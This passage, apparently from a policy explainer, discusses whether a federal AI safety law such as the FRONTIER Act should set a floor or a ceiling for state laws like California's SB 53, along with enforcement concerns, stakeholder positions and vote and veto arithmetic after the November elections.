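The trade looks worse if federal officials don't enforce the rules. The Under Secretary would be an appointee of the Commerce Secretary, in an administration that has preferred voluntary agreements to regulation. State attorneys general could sue under the FRONTIER Act, but their cases would have to stop if the Justice Department filed its own case over the same violations. A friendly administration could then settle for a small sum, and the state could not continue its case. If the federal law were only a floor, the state could still sue under its own law.

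Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued against the June draft, saying that state lawmakers have acted as a backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled and that blocking them would be a "generational mistake". Speed matters more for AI than it did for spam or cars. Congress has yet to pass any general AI safety law, so it may be slow to fix one that proves inadequate.

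Alan Butler of EPIC suggested a way to get a single standard without ruling out stricter state laws. He said Congress should match the strongest protections that states have adopted and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts under ordinary preemption law. Companies would then follow one standard until a state passed a stricter law, which is the situation Schruers wants to avoid.

The two sides disagree less about the rules themselves than about whether Congress should let states require more. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates both already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits.

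### After the November elections

In January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. This makes a bill that bars states from exceeding federal standards very unlikely to pass. Ted Lieu of California, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post in November, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported. He is writing a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that sets a floor, which states could exceed. But he said in December 2025 that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress sets a "reasonable standard".

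A floor could pass both houses. It would need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, including at least four from Republicans if every Democrat voted for it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who favors strong AI legislation, says he thinks that is probably achievable and names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican senators who have pushed for action.

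Trump's veto is a much higher barrier. If everyone votes, overriding it takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even with every Democrat, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Wiblin expects that to be hard at today's level of concern, unless Congress weakens the rules until they do little. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical in June of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies. Trump has since signed an accord in which six companies wrote that it "may make sense" to turn its promises into law, so he might accept a modest bill. He would have less reason to accept one that also protects California's right to go further.

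Democrats can block any bill that overrides SB 53, and Trump can probably block any bill that builds on it. This stalemate helps the states because their laws stay in force. Companies that want a single federal rule now have to offer the new majority something better than the existing state laws.

The current bills will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Trahan can then introduce her own text in a House that her party controls, with or without Obernolte. His support would still help, because a bill with a Republican author is easier to defend in the Senate and harder for Trump to dismiss as partisan.

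Supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defense bill in 2025 and could try again, but they do not appear to have done so this winter. The AI-related additions that Lau and colleagues describe would restrict chip exports to China, which leaders of both parties support. Wiblin suggests that advocates of safety rules could use must-pass bills next year, because presidents find it harder to veto such a bill over a single provision.

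Nobody on the December panel expected quick results. Schruers predicted some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. Butler did not expect a signed law within a year, and Fiefia had little confidence in one either. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his frontier bill in Utah in the coming session, and lawmakers there are considering mandatory audits.
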